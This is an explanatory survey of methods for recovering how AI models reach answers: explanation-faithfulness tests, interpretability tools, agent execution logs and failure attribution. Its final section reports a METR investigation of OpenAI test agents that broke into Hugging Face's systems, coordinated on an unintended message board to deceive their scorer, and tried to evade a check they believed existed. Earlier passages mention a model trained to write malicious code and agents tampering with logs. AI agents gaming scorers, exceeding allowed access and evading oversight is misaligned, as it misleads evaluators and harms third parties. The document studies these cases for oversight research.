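Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made yes-or-no decisions about health, business and ethics, and explained them. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

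gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Because models answer inconsistently, even a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations gave 35.6%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar test with people as well as AI judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

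Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in all five families, which they interpret as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The difference also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write reasoning traces, which suggests that it doesn't depend only on models reading their own traces.

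The difference was small, though. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. In every family, explanations from models outside the family provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore something another model could also write, such as a sensible account of why someone would give that answer. The remaining advantage could come from similarity, as Song and colleagues argue, since the other models all belonged to different families. In some cases, the models gave the explanation before the answer, so the results don't apply only to explanations written afterwards.

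Some explanations were misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and hit the men. The principle could reasonably justify the first decision, but the second shows that it didn't determine the model's choice.

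Training models to write better explanations hasn't solved this problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations of their own behaviour, then gave the resulting explanations to other models to help them predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong predictors.

Users can check some explanations by asking the model what change to the question would have led to a different answer, then making that change in a new conversation. *Mind the Gap* found that the changes models suggest don't always change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also give different answers to the same question. Users therefore need to run both versions of the question several times to tell whether the change made a difference.

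## Can repeated tests or a look inside single out the process?

A single answer can reveal no more about a model's steps than the investigator's uncertainty about that answer before seeing it. But running the model on different questions produces answers that can each rule out some of the methods it might have used. Teachers do something similar when a pupil hands in answers without working, and researchers in the 1970s wrote programs that inferred a pupil's method from the mistakes.

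*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists dozens of faulty subtraction methods, called bugs, from an analysis of thousands of pupils' tests. With one bug, the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller one is on top. With another, the pupil borrows ten for the units column but doesn't reduce the tens digit. Both bugs give 45 for 52 − 17, but for 52 − 18 the first gives 46 and the second gives 44.

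| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing the tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 11 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 52 − 18 | 34 | 46 | 44 |
| 81 − 38 | 43 | 57 | 53 |

The two bugs give the same answer when the problem requires no borrowing or when the lower units digit is five more than the upper one. They give different answers for 40 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits. If a teacher sets ten two-digit problems with random units digits, the chance that none of them distinguishes the two bugs is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

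### Guesses that fit every answer so far

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who followed a consistent procedure for addition, although his arithmetic seemed random to his teacher for much of a school year. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and dropped the other digit. For 2,975 + 1,828, he therefore wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803. That sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, assumed that he had trouble with word problems too.

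Their program represents a skill as a network of small procedures, such as adding a column or borrowing from the next column. Each procedure has a correct version and usually two or three faulty ones. The program runs the faulty versions, alone and in combination, and picks out those that reproduce the pupil's answers. For 15,300 − 9,522, the faulty versions produced more than 20 different wrong answers. But several faulty versions can lead to the same wrong answer, and a pupil with several misconceptions can still get a problem right.

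Poorly chosen questions can fail to expose a wrong guess. In BUGGY, a training game for teachers, the computer plays a pupil with a bug, and the players set it problems until they think they know the bug. One team started from the answer 17 + 5 = 13. They guessed that the pupil added the carried 1 to the units digit, which turns 12 into 3, and the similar problems they tried all fitted this guess. The computer then asked them to predict the pupil's answer to 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the pupil answered 15. When they tried larger numbers, the pupil gave 21 for 51 + 1,707. Each of the pupil's answers is the sum of all the digits in the problem.

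Even good questions help only if the pupil uses the same method throughout. Brown and VanLehn attributed a bug to a pupil only if it reproduced the pupil's answers on a whole test, which makes a chance match unlikely. However, Orey and Burton (1992) note in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that such diagnostic programs failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have made careless slips, switched methods or had bugs that nobody had catalogued.

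Language models probably pose the same problem, because a model with four ways to multiply 17 by 24 can use different ones in different runs. Repeating the question may then show how often it uses each method, but not which one it used to answer a particular user.

### Methods that always agree

If two methods give the same answer to every input, no number of answers can show which one was used. One subtraction bug that Brown and VanLehn describe is to stop when the lower number runs out of digits, which turns 439 − 4 into 5. They derive this bug in two ways. A pupil who hasn't learned what to do with a blank space may skip each column that has one, or may give up on the rest of the problem. Either way, the pupil writes only the 5.

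The same is true of Euclid's method and factorising, so a model's perfect record at finding greatest common divisors isn't evidence for either.

When the answers fit more than one method, an investigator might choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this fails for the related problem of working out what someone wants from what they do.

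### Inferring goals from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows a person's entire policy π, the action the person would take in every possible situation. They divide whatever produces this policy into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents the person's goals by giving each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and represents how the person pursues goals, including any biases. A planner and reward function together fit the behaviour if p(R) = π.

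Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they use a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Without assumptions about how people plan, behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goals. An assistant that acts on a guess about those goals can do badly, because whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible amount.

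Suppose someone keeps losing at chess. The natural explanation is that they want to win but play badly. The paper gives three other pairs that fit any behaviour, which look like this for the chess player:

| Goal | Way of planning |
|---|---|
| No preferences | Always makes these moves |
| To make exactly these moves | Picks the most rewarding move each turn |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Picks the least rewarding move each turn |

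Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the three odd pairs, because they are among the simplest explanations available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair that fits gives π when p is applied to R, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The odd pairs require only π and a few lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The natural explanation must also describe what the player wants and where their play goes wrong, which probably takes more bits.

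Simplicity doesn't even settle whether the player wants to win or lose. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward before applying p. The two reversals then cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

When someone wants to win but plays badly, the same moves can therefore be explained as a bad attempt to lose. The two explanations are almost equally complex, because reversing the signs takes only a few bits.

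These results about simplicity are less rigorous than the first theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a programming language in which the natural explanation takes a single character. They argue that the results hold for "reasonable" languages, but what makes a language reasonable is an open question. They conclude that an observer has to assume what counts as a goal or a bias, because the observer can't learn this from observation alone.

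### From goals to reasoning steps

The first theorem applies almost unchanged to reasoning traces. For any trace and any answer, there is a possible process that produces the answer after the trace, even if that process ignores the trace. Researchers therefore can't tell from a trace and an answer alone whether the trace produced the answer, so they delete or alter steps to see whether the answer changes.

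The argument about simplicity applies only partly here. A program for Euclid's method is shorter than one that factorises both numbers, so an investigator who always chose the simplest method would be wrong about a model that factorised. But simplicity does rule out some alternatives, such as an enormous table listing the answer for every pair of numbers.

Reasoning steps are also usually more definite than goals. A brain may not contain a separate reward function and planner, so even complete knowledge of it might leave several ways to divide goals from planning. But if a network worked out 17 × 20 on the way to 408, some of its internal numbers should represent 340, and changing them should change the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what we can infer from behaviour, so it doesn't rule out finding such a step by looking inside the network.

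### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers have told apart methods that give identical answers in small networks that learned modular addition. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that such networks learn, both of which start by placing the numbers around a circle.

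The Clock method adds the angles of the two numbers, θa and θb. A network can represent a point on the circle by its coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, so adding angles involves multiplying coordinates:

cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint between 1 and 1 is at 1, opposite 7. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line through 1 and 7. Each sum has its own line through the centre, like the cuts across a pizza, so a network can find the sum by identifying the line.

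The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((θa − θb)/2)| times the radius, so the midpoint gives little information when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel. If each copy arranges the numbers differently around its circle, the copies will be unreliable for different pairs.

Researchers can use this weakness to tell the methods apart. With the Pizza method, the network's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, but with an ideal Clock method it doesn't. Someone who sees only the answers can't use this difference, because both methods give correct answers.

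Networks switched sharply between the two methods as the researchers varied layer width and attention strength. Some networks learned more complicated methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that the Clock method resembles the way people read a clock, while the Pizza method is unfamiliar. Anyone who guessed a network's method from its answers would probably have chosen the Clock, and would sometimes have been wrong.

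The two methods may be less different than they seem. A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11.

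In both kinds of network, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together leave only one. In one Pizza network, for example, neurons that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers four higher and four lower. When the researchers reordered the numbers, the Pizza neurons looked almost identical to simpler ones.

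The two networks follow the same overall plan but carry it out in different steps, so whether they use the same method depends on the level of description. An investigator has to decide which level matters before internal evidence can show how a network got its answer.

### Attribution graphs

The internal computations of large language models are much harder to analyze. One method is attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers used to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

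To build such a graph, researchers first train replacement units, called features, to imitate the network's neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each may respond to many unrelated things. There are far more features than neurons, and training keeps most features inactive at any moment, so each one is more likely to represent something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

The researchers run a prompt and record which features are active. They add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original network's. They also copy the original run's attention pattern, which determines how much each position draws on the others, and hold it fixed. They can then calculate how much each feature contributed directly to later features and to the output, and these contributions are the links in the graph.

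The graph usually has too many links to read, so the researchers remove the weak ones, then group and label the remaining features. To test the result, they suppress or add features in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The graphs are far from complete. Each correction stands for computation that the features don't explain, and because the attention pattern is fixed, a graph doesn't show why the network drew on one part of the text and not another. The Anthropic researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Published examples come mostly from that quarter, so they may not be typical of how the model produces its answers.

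### Several explanations of one network

Even if a graph passes its tests, other graphs might pass them too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks had learned simple functions with true-or-false inputs and outputs.

Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways. They may find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. Or they may start with an algorithm, search for internal states that correspond to its variables, and change those states to check that the output responds as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues found that neither approach gave a unique explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms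 could also pass the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's internal state.

Suppose a network returns "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and one of its internal numbers counts the true inputs. The network might be checking whether the count is one, or whether it is odd. The count is always 0, 1 or 2, so both descriptions fit every run, and copying the count from one run to another doesn't distinguish them. A researcher could set the count to 3 and see what the network returns. But the count is never 3 in normal use, so the result might be weak evidence of how the network produces its usual answers.

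Differences like this one may not matter much, since both descriptions include the count and its effect on the answer. The problem is more serious if two circuits reproduce the behaviour but only one includes the influence an investigator is looking for, such as a hint in the prompt. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires explanations to pass several complementary kinds of test, which could exclude some candidates. It is unclear how common the problem is in large models, which have room for many more alternatives, but researchers can also test each explanation on a much wider range of behaviour.

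### Recovering text from internal states

Internal states can also reveal text that the final answer leaves out. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims that different input texts lead to different internal states. If so, someone who had the internal state could in principle recover the exact input text. A final answer doesn't allow this, because different inputs can produce the same answer.

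Some of a network's operations discard information. For example, normalisation rescales a list of numbers, so a list and its double can give the same result. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that language models aren't invertible if the input can be any list of numbers. A search for an input that reproduces a given output may find one that looks nothing like the original. But real inputs are sequences of tokens, which are only a tiny fraction of those lists. The paper regards language models as invertible for these inputs, as long as someone can find a practical way to reverse them.

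The model's internal states as it produces an answer depend on the hidden trace, so if the claim is right, a single state could be enough to identify the trace word for word.

Finite precision limits how many token sequences a model's state can distinguish. If a state takes up 65,536 bits and a token carries up to 17.6, the state can't distinguish between all possible sequences of more than about 3,700 tokens. Real traces are much more predictable than random tokens, though, so the state behind a 6,000-token trace could still identify it.

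Recovering the trace in this way still wouldn't show which parts of it affected the answer.

### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a way to translate some internal states into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A small change to the state h at one layer changes the states at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a single table for each layer:

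J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a state by J estimates that state's effect on the final layer in an average context. The network's usual last step turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the state tends to make the model use, immediately or later.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, and words related to introspection, such as "thoughts". In other examples, the lens showed signs that a model had noticed a bug in some code or had recognised search results as an attempt to manipulate it. For a model trained to write malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick".

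A word's appearance in the lens doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. The lens averages over many prompts, so it measures a state's general tendency to produce a word, and an investigator needs a further test to find the word's role in a particular answer. Gurnee and colleagues can swap the strengths of two words in a state, leave the rest of the state unchanged and see what the model writes. Suppose the lens shows "340" while a model multiplies 17 by 24. If swapping it with "240" changed the answer from 408 to 308, this would be strong evidence that the model had used 340 as a step.

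The researchers also suppressed these representations altogether. The model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and suppressing the representations that the training had added largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that a model reasons partly with the same representations that it uses to report its thoughts. The information needed for an accurate report may therefore sometimes be available, although this doesn't show that the reports are accurate.

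Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an imperfect tool. Its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Most of the network's features also lie outside the set of representations it finds. The lens might therefore miss an automatic process such as the parallel paths in Haiku's addition.

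Much of the response to the paper has been about its comparison with human consciousness. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a response by two neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work. The paper changed partly because of several rounds of comments between them and one of the researchers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences. For recovering reasoning, tests on open models are more useful than that debate, because outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal states.

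### Predicting whether a correct answer will hold up

If internal evidence identifies a model's method, it should help predict how the model will do on new questions. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) argue that much research on models' internals consists of compelling case studies that are hard to compare or generalise. They propose a competition based on olympiad-level mathematics problems that a model has already solved. Entrants predict whether the model will still be right after a particular kind of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The organisers then run the model on many altered versions, and if it fails on most of them, they classify its original success as not robust.

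They tried two simple prediction methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model. A classifier using the model's internal state at the end of the question was right 58.4% of the time (±7.5 percentage points). Another, using signs of the model's confidence while it wrote its reasoning, was right 69.2% of the time (±10.1 points). Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the first result may be little better than chance.

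Entrants may do much better than these baselines. But it is possible to predict that a method will fail without identifying the method. And anyone who can run the model on altered versions of the problem can directly measure what the classifiers estimate.

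## What can a partial, structured record recover?

Most of the methods described so far work backwards from a finished answer or require access to the inside of the network. A developer can also record what a model does while it works. This is most useful for agents. The software around the model carries out their actions, such as running a program or sending a message to another agent, so it can log each one without relying on the model's own account.

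To judge how much of a model's computation can be recovered from a partial, structured log, an investigator has to know where each link between the log's entries came from.

### Recorded, declared and inferred links

Suppose an agent is writing a report on a city and asks a second agent for the population. The second agent replies "4.2 million". The same figure appears in the report, with a note crediting the reply.

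*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, classifies links by their origin. The software can record some links, for example that the second agent sent the message and that the first agent's input included it. The note crediting the reply is a declared link because it comes from the agent itself. A person or another model works out an inferred link later, such as the claim that the report would have given a different figure without the reply.

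The log isn't enough to verify that last claim. The first agent may have learned the population from its training data, in which case it would have written "4.2 million" even without the message. Checking this requires removing or changing the message and running the agent again, or tracking how information moves through the system. Steps that the software itself triggers are an exception. If a program always runs a test when a file changes, the test depends on the change by design, and the software can log that dependency directly.

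Wang and colleagues regard declared links as the weakest kind, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored note it never mentions. They also class any dependency read from a reasoning trace as declared, because the model wrote the trace, and hint tests have shown how much such text can leave out. They don't count the order of events as a link, because neighbouring log entries may be unrelated.

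The survey also distinguishes what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion. A false note in an agent's memory can lead it to delete a file, even though the note doesn't justify the deletion. Two agents can also work in different ways and end with the same evidence for the same conclusion. A complete list of supporting evidence is therefore not enough to reconstruct a run.

### A record of a database failure

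Ordinary logs contain few declared links in a form that software can search. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a format called the Agent Execution Record, which requires the agent to state its reasons at every step. Vispute and Kadam, who work on cloud infrastructure at Oracle, use the example of an agent that investigates why users can't connect to a database.

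The database runs on several machines, or nodes. Each has a listener, a program that accepts incoming connections. The agent starts with a plan to check the database's network name, then the listeners, the network and any recent changes. For each step, it records its intent, an observation about what the tool's result means, and an inference about what to do next.

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
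| Intent | Look up the database's name to rule out a network cause | Check the listener on every node to find the failing one |
| Tool result | The name leads to three addresses | Nodes 1 and 2 are fine, node 3 has no listener |
| Observation | The name lookup is healthy and all three addresses are responding | Node 3's listener is down, which explains the failed connections |
| Inference | Rule out the name lookup and move on to the listeners | This is the immediate cause but not the root cause, so investigate node 3 |

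After step 2, the agent writes a second version of its plan and names step 2 as the reason for the change. Two steps later, it concludes that node 3 ran out of memory. Its verdict lists steps 2, 3 and 4 as evidence, along with the explanations it rejected and the step that ruled out each one.

Keeping the tool's result separate from the agent's observation makes mistakes easier to find, and this example seems to contain one. Looking up a name returns addresses without contacting them, so step 1 doesn't show that any of them are responding. The agent later cites step 1 as proof that all the nodes were reachable, and so rules out a network failure. Step 2 would have been better evidence, because it returned a status for every node.

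The verdict's list of evidence also records what supports the verdict, not how the agent reached it. The list omits step 1, which Vispute and Kadam describe as exploratory, although by the agent's own account the result of that step led it to move on to the listeners.

### Same actions, different intentions

Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably fill in these fields afterwards from an ordinary log. In one run, the agent might check the listeners because it is working through each layer of the system in order. In another, it might check them because it noticed that the error message contained "TNS", a prefix in the database's connection errors. Both runs make the same tool calls and get the same results, so the log doesn't distinguish them. The difference could matter in the next incident if the error message doesn't contain "TNS".

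Their claim is limited. They accept that a log may include the model's full responses, and that these may contain the agent's reason. But the agent may not have stated a reason, or may have given a rationalisation. The wording also varies from run to run, which makes it hard to compare thousands of investigations.

A required intent field makes agents state their reasons and makes the records easier to compare, but the stated reasons may still be rationalisations. If the second agent wrote that it was checking each layer in order, its record would look the same as the first agent's. The actions can't confirm which intention is true because they fit both. An investigator could learn more by deleting "TNS" from the error message and running the agent again.

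Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the fields contain what the agent reports about its reasoning, which may differ from its internal computation. An agent may also fill them with plausible text that has little content. Vispute and Kadam compare the records to doctors' case notes, which are useful for audits even though doctors write them about their own work. They add that asking for structured reasons often improves a model's responses, in which case keeping the record also changes the behaviour it records.

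### Checking the agent's account

Part of the record can come from sources other than the agent. Vispute and Kadam describe three programs that log the agent's actions. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response, another logs commands, and the third watches for changes to files. After the run, another program compares these logs with the agent's own record. It checks for actions that the agent left out or made up, and for tool names and inputs that don't match, then calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

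In one such mismatch, an agent reports searching in the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. The comparison can also show whether an agent that planned to rule out a network name problem ever looked up the name. The check is useful, but an agent can pass it while giving a false reason. Both runs that checked the listeners would get a perfect score.

The evidence that the system works is preliminary. Vispute and Kadam have used it on an agent that diagnoses faults. They also outline an evaluation in which experts would rate the stated intent of 50 randomly chosen steps, but they report no results from it yet. The only figures they give are size estimates for an invented ten-step investigation, which would take up 25 to 130 kilobytes as an Agent Execution Record and about 560 kilobytes as a series of saved states.

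The comparison also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the independent logs. Vispute and Kadam write-protect them, which helps, but a capable agent may get around this. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of logging systems and found no mention of signatures or other measures that would reveal later changes to the logs. A reader of those logs therefore has to trust whoever keeps them.

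### Rebuilding links from an ordinary log

Most existing logs have no fields for intent and only list events chronologically. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that tries to recover the dependencies between events from such a log. The prototype represents each tool call as an action and each input or result as an object, then looks for results that later actions used.

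The program first looks for exact matches, such as a file name that one call returns and a later call contains, and links those calls. It then collects weaker candidate links, such as those between calls that share a number, a search term or a column heading. Finally, a language model reviews the draft and proposes changes, and the program accepts only those that refer to existing entries and keep causes before effects. The program keeps the three kinds of link separate so that readers can see which ones rest on a model's judgement.

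In one demonstration, an agent used a series of tools to calculate a frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log was one long list of calls, and the structure of the calculation is hard to see there because related calls can be far apart. The rebuilt graph showed that several independent quantities fed into a single constant, that the agent used this constant in two separate energy calculations, and that it combined their results to get the final frequency.

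This works well when information passes from one call to the next in a recognisable form. But an exact match doesn't prove dependence, because the agent may have taken the file name from the user's instructions rather than the earlier result. A result can also influence a later call without any matching text. In the database example, the first call returned three network addresses and the second requested the status of all nodes. The two calls have no text in common, but the agent gave the first call's result as its reason for making the second.

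Wu and colleagues hand-labelled 234 true dependencies in ten logs to test the program. They describe the early results as promising but give no accuracy figure.

### Records that decide what an agent may do

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes another kind of record, for individual claims, with fields for the claim, the premises and evidence behind it, the objections to it, any missing evidence and a verdict. Nobody can edit a stored record, so each correction is a new version linked to the old one. The paper also proposes that an agent shouldn't be able to store a memory or go ahead with a plan until such a record exists.

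Chang and Chang illustrate this with a rescue operation during a flood. A model predicts that a plan will succeed, but its own scores indicate that the situation is unlike its training data. The system therefore defers the decision, requests a drone observation, revises the claim and approves a different part of the plan. Chang and Chang leave a working test to later research.

If the software really blocks every plan without a verdict, the rule makes carrying out a plan depend on the verdict, and the record captures that link. But the record may not show how the model arrived at the claim. Any program may write the record, and the procedure that Chang and Chang suggest fills in premises that the original text left unstated. Those premises may complete the argument without having played any part in producing it.

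*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a similar system for decisions such as whether someone qualifies for a public benefit. A language model drafts the argument, and a separate program rejects any claim that is neither linked to an approved source nor labeled as an assumption that a person must approve. Moghaddam says this keeps unsupported claims out of the record. But none of the program's listed checks tests whether the source supports the claim, so a false claim could get through with a link to an irrelevant passage in an approved document.

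### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers have measured how well agent logs can be used to identify the agent and the step responsible when a group of agents fails at a task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail.

A common test is Who&When, a benchmark from the 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed agent runs, each labeled with the decisive step. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so their mistakes may differ from those of current agents.

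*DeFA* (2026) reports new results on this benchmark for a standard method called Step-by-Step, using three language models as the investigator. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the method had to find | Lowest of the three | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible agent | 41.3 | 46.7 |
| The exact step | 22.3 | 27.2 |
| A step no more than one away | 41.3 | 41.8 |
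| A step no more than three away | 59.2 | 60.9 |

Step-by-Step is a baseline in *DeFA*, and specialised methods may do better. AgenTracer, for example, is a model trained for this task on about 2,500 labelled failures. Still, the investigators here misidentified the faulty step about three times out of four, even though they had the whole log.

The scores that allow a margin of three steps may make the method look more accurate than it is. A random guess would be within three steps of a randomly placed error 58% of the time in a log of ten steps, but only 14% of the time in a log of 50. The figure of about 60% is therefore hard to interpret without the lengths of the logs. Being close to the error also doesn't guarantee finding the right agent. With the first of the three models, the method came within three steps of the error in 60.9% of runs but named the right agent in 46.7%, so in at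 least 14% of runs it was close but named the wrong agent.

The labels are uncertain too, because someone who reads a failed run and picks out the decisive step is also inferring that the step caused the failure. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, gets its labels from an experiment. *ReCast* (2026), a paper unrelated to the RECAST system for rebuilding hidden traces, explains that the benchmark's developers took successful runs, introduced one error into each, and kept those that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause.

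These labels are better evidence of causation, but an artificial error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes on its own. Chance can also affect which cases the researchers keep. If an agent fails 10% of the time anyway, about one harmless change in ten will seem to cause a failure, unless they control the random choices or repeat each run.

### What it takes to replay a run

Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can in theory reproduce a run, but in practice they need the whole prompt, including the developer's hidden instructions and any documents the software retrieved. They also need the exact version of the weights, which a provider may have replaced under the same product name.

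Anyone rerunning an agent also needs the recorded result of every tool call, because the world may have changed since the original run. If an engineer has restarted the listener on node 3, for example, the same check now returns a healthy status, and the investigation takes a different course.

The arithmetic also has to give the same results. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. Adding 4 to 10,000 gives 10,004, which rounds back to 10,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. But if the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 10,008 rounds to 10,010. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling at the time.

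The differences are tiny and rarely change which token the software picks, but a changed token becomes part of the input for all the later ones. If rounding had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing each token, a trace of 6,000 tokens would come out identical only about 55% of the time.

An investigator can avoid this problem if the provider kept the text of the trace, because recomputing the internal states from stored tokens doesn't require choosing the tokens again. Exact arithmetic matters most when the trace was deleted and an investigator wants to recover it.

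The Agent Execution Record covers part of this list. In the database example, it identifies the model, the prompt version and the retrieved passages, and contains the tool results, but has no entry for the random choices. Vispute and Kadam use it for what they call mock replay, in which a different model or prompt works through the same investigation with the recorded results. This can show whether a new model would reach the same verdict from the same evidence, but not how the old model reached its verdict, because the replay runs a different model.

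### Changing one element

To test a dependency, the investigator changes one element of a replay, leaves everything before it the same, and lets the run continue. In the database example, they could change node 3's status to healthy. If the agent still blamed node 3's memory, its diagnosis didn't depend on that status.

Because agents vary from run to run, the investigator has to compare several changed runs with several unchanged ones:

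effect = share of unchanged runs with the outcome − share of changed runs with the outcome

In the population example, suppose the report gives 4.2 million in 19 of 20 runs with the second agent's reply, and in 4 of 20 runs without it. The reply then raises the chance of that figure by 75 percentage points. This is good evidence that the figure generally depends on the reply. It is slightly weaker evidence that the figure depended on the reply in the original run, because the agent might have written 4.2 million in that run anyway.

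Reusing the random numbers from the original run brings the test closer to that run, but only up to the first token that differs. After that, the same numbers select from different options.

Agents also cause a problem that doesn't arise with a single answer. After the change, the agent may call a tool it didn't call before, so the log contains no result for that call. If node 3 looks healthy, for example, the agent might inspect the network instead. The investigator must then run the call on a copy of the system, simulate it or make up a result. If the result is unrealistic, the agent may respond to that rather than to the original change.

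### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is one of the largest attempts so far to work out from records why agents acted as they did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

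The investigators had two main sets of records. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other on a shared message board that OpenAI had not intended the agents to have. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with their actions and raw reasoning traces. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

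The agents could have broken in for several reasons, such as to get the answers to their test or to learn how OpenAI would score it. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so correct solutions would have been of little use to them. The attack also grew out of earlier projects on the message board that aimed to deceive the scorer.

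The agents' messages and traces showed that they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their effort went into getting around that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented it. Nobody could have worked out the agents' false belief from the test itself. An investigator who knew how the scorer really worked, but had only a list of the agents' actions, might have found no reason for their effort.

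The messages are also stronger evidence than reasons an agent gives afterward, because the agents wrote them while they worked, and other agents read them and acted on them. The records show that nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent. Whether those nine would have done something similar without the tasks has to be inferred, because the records alone can't establish it.

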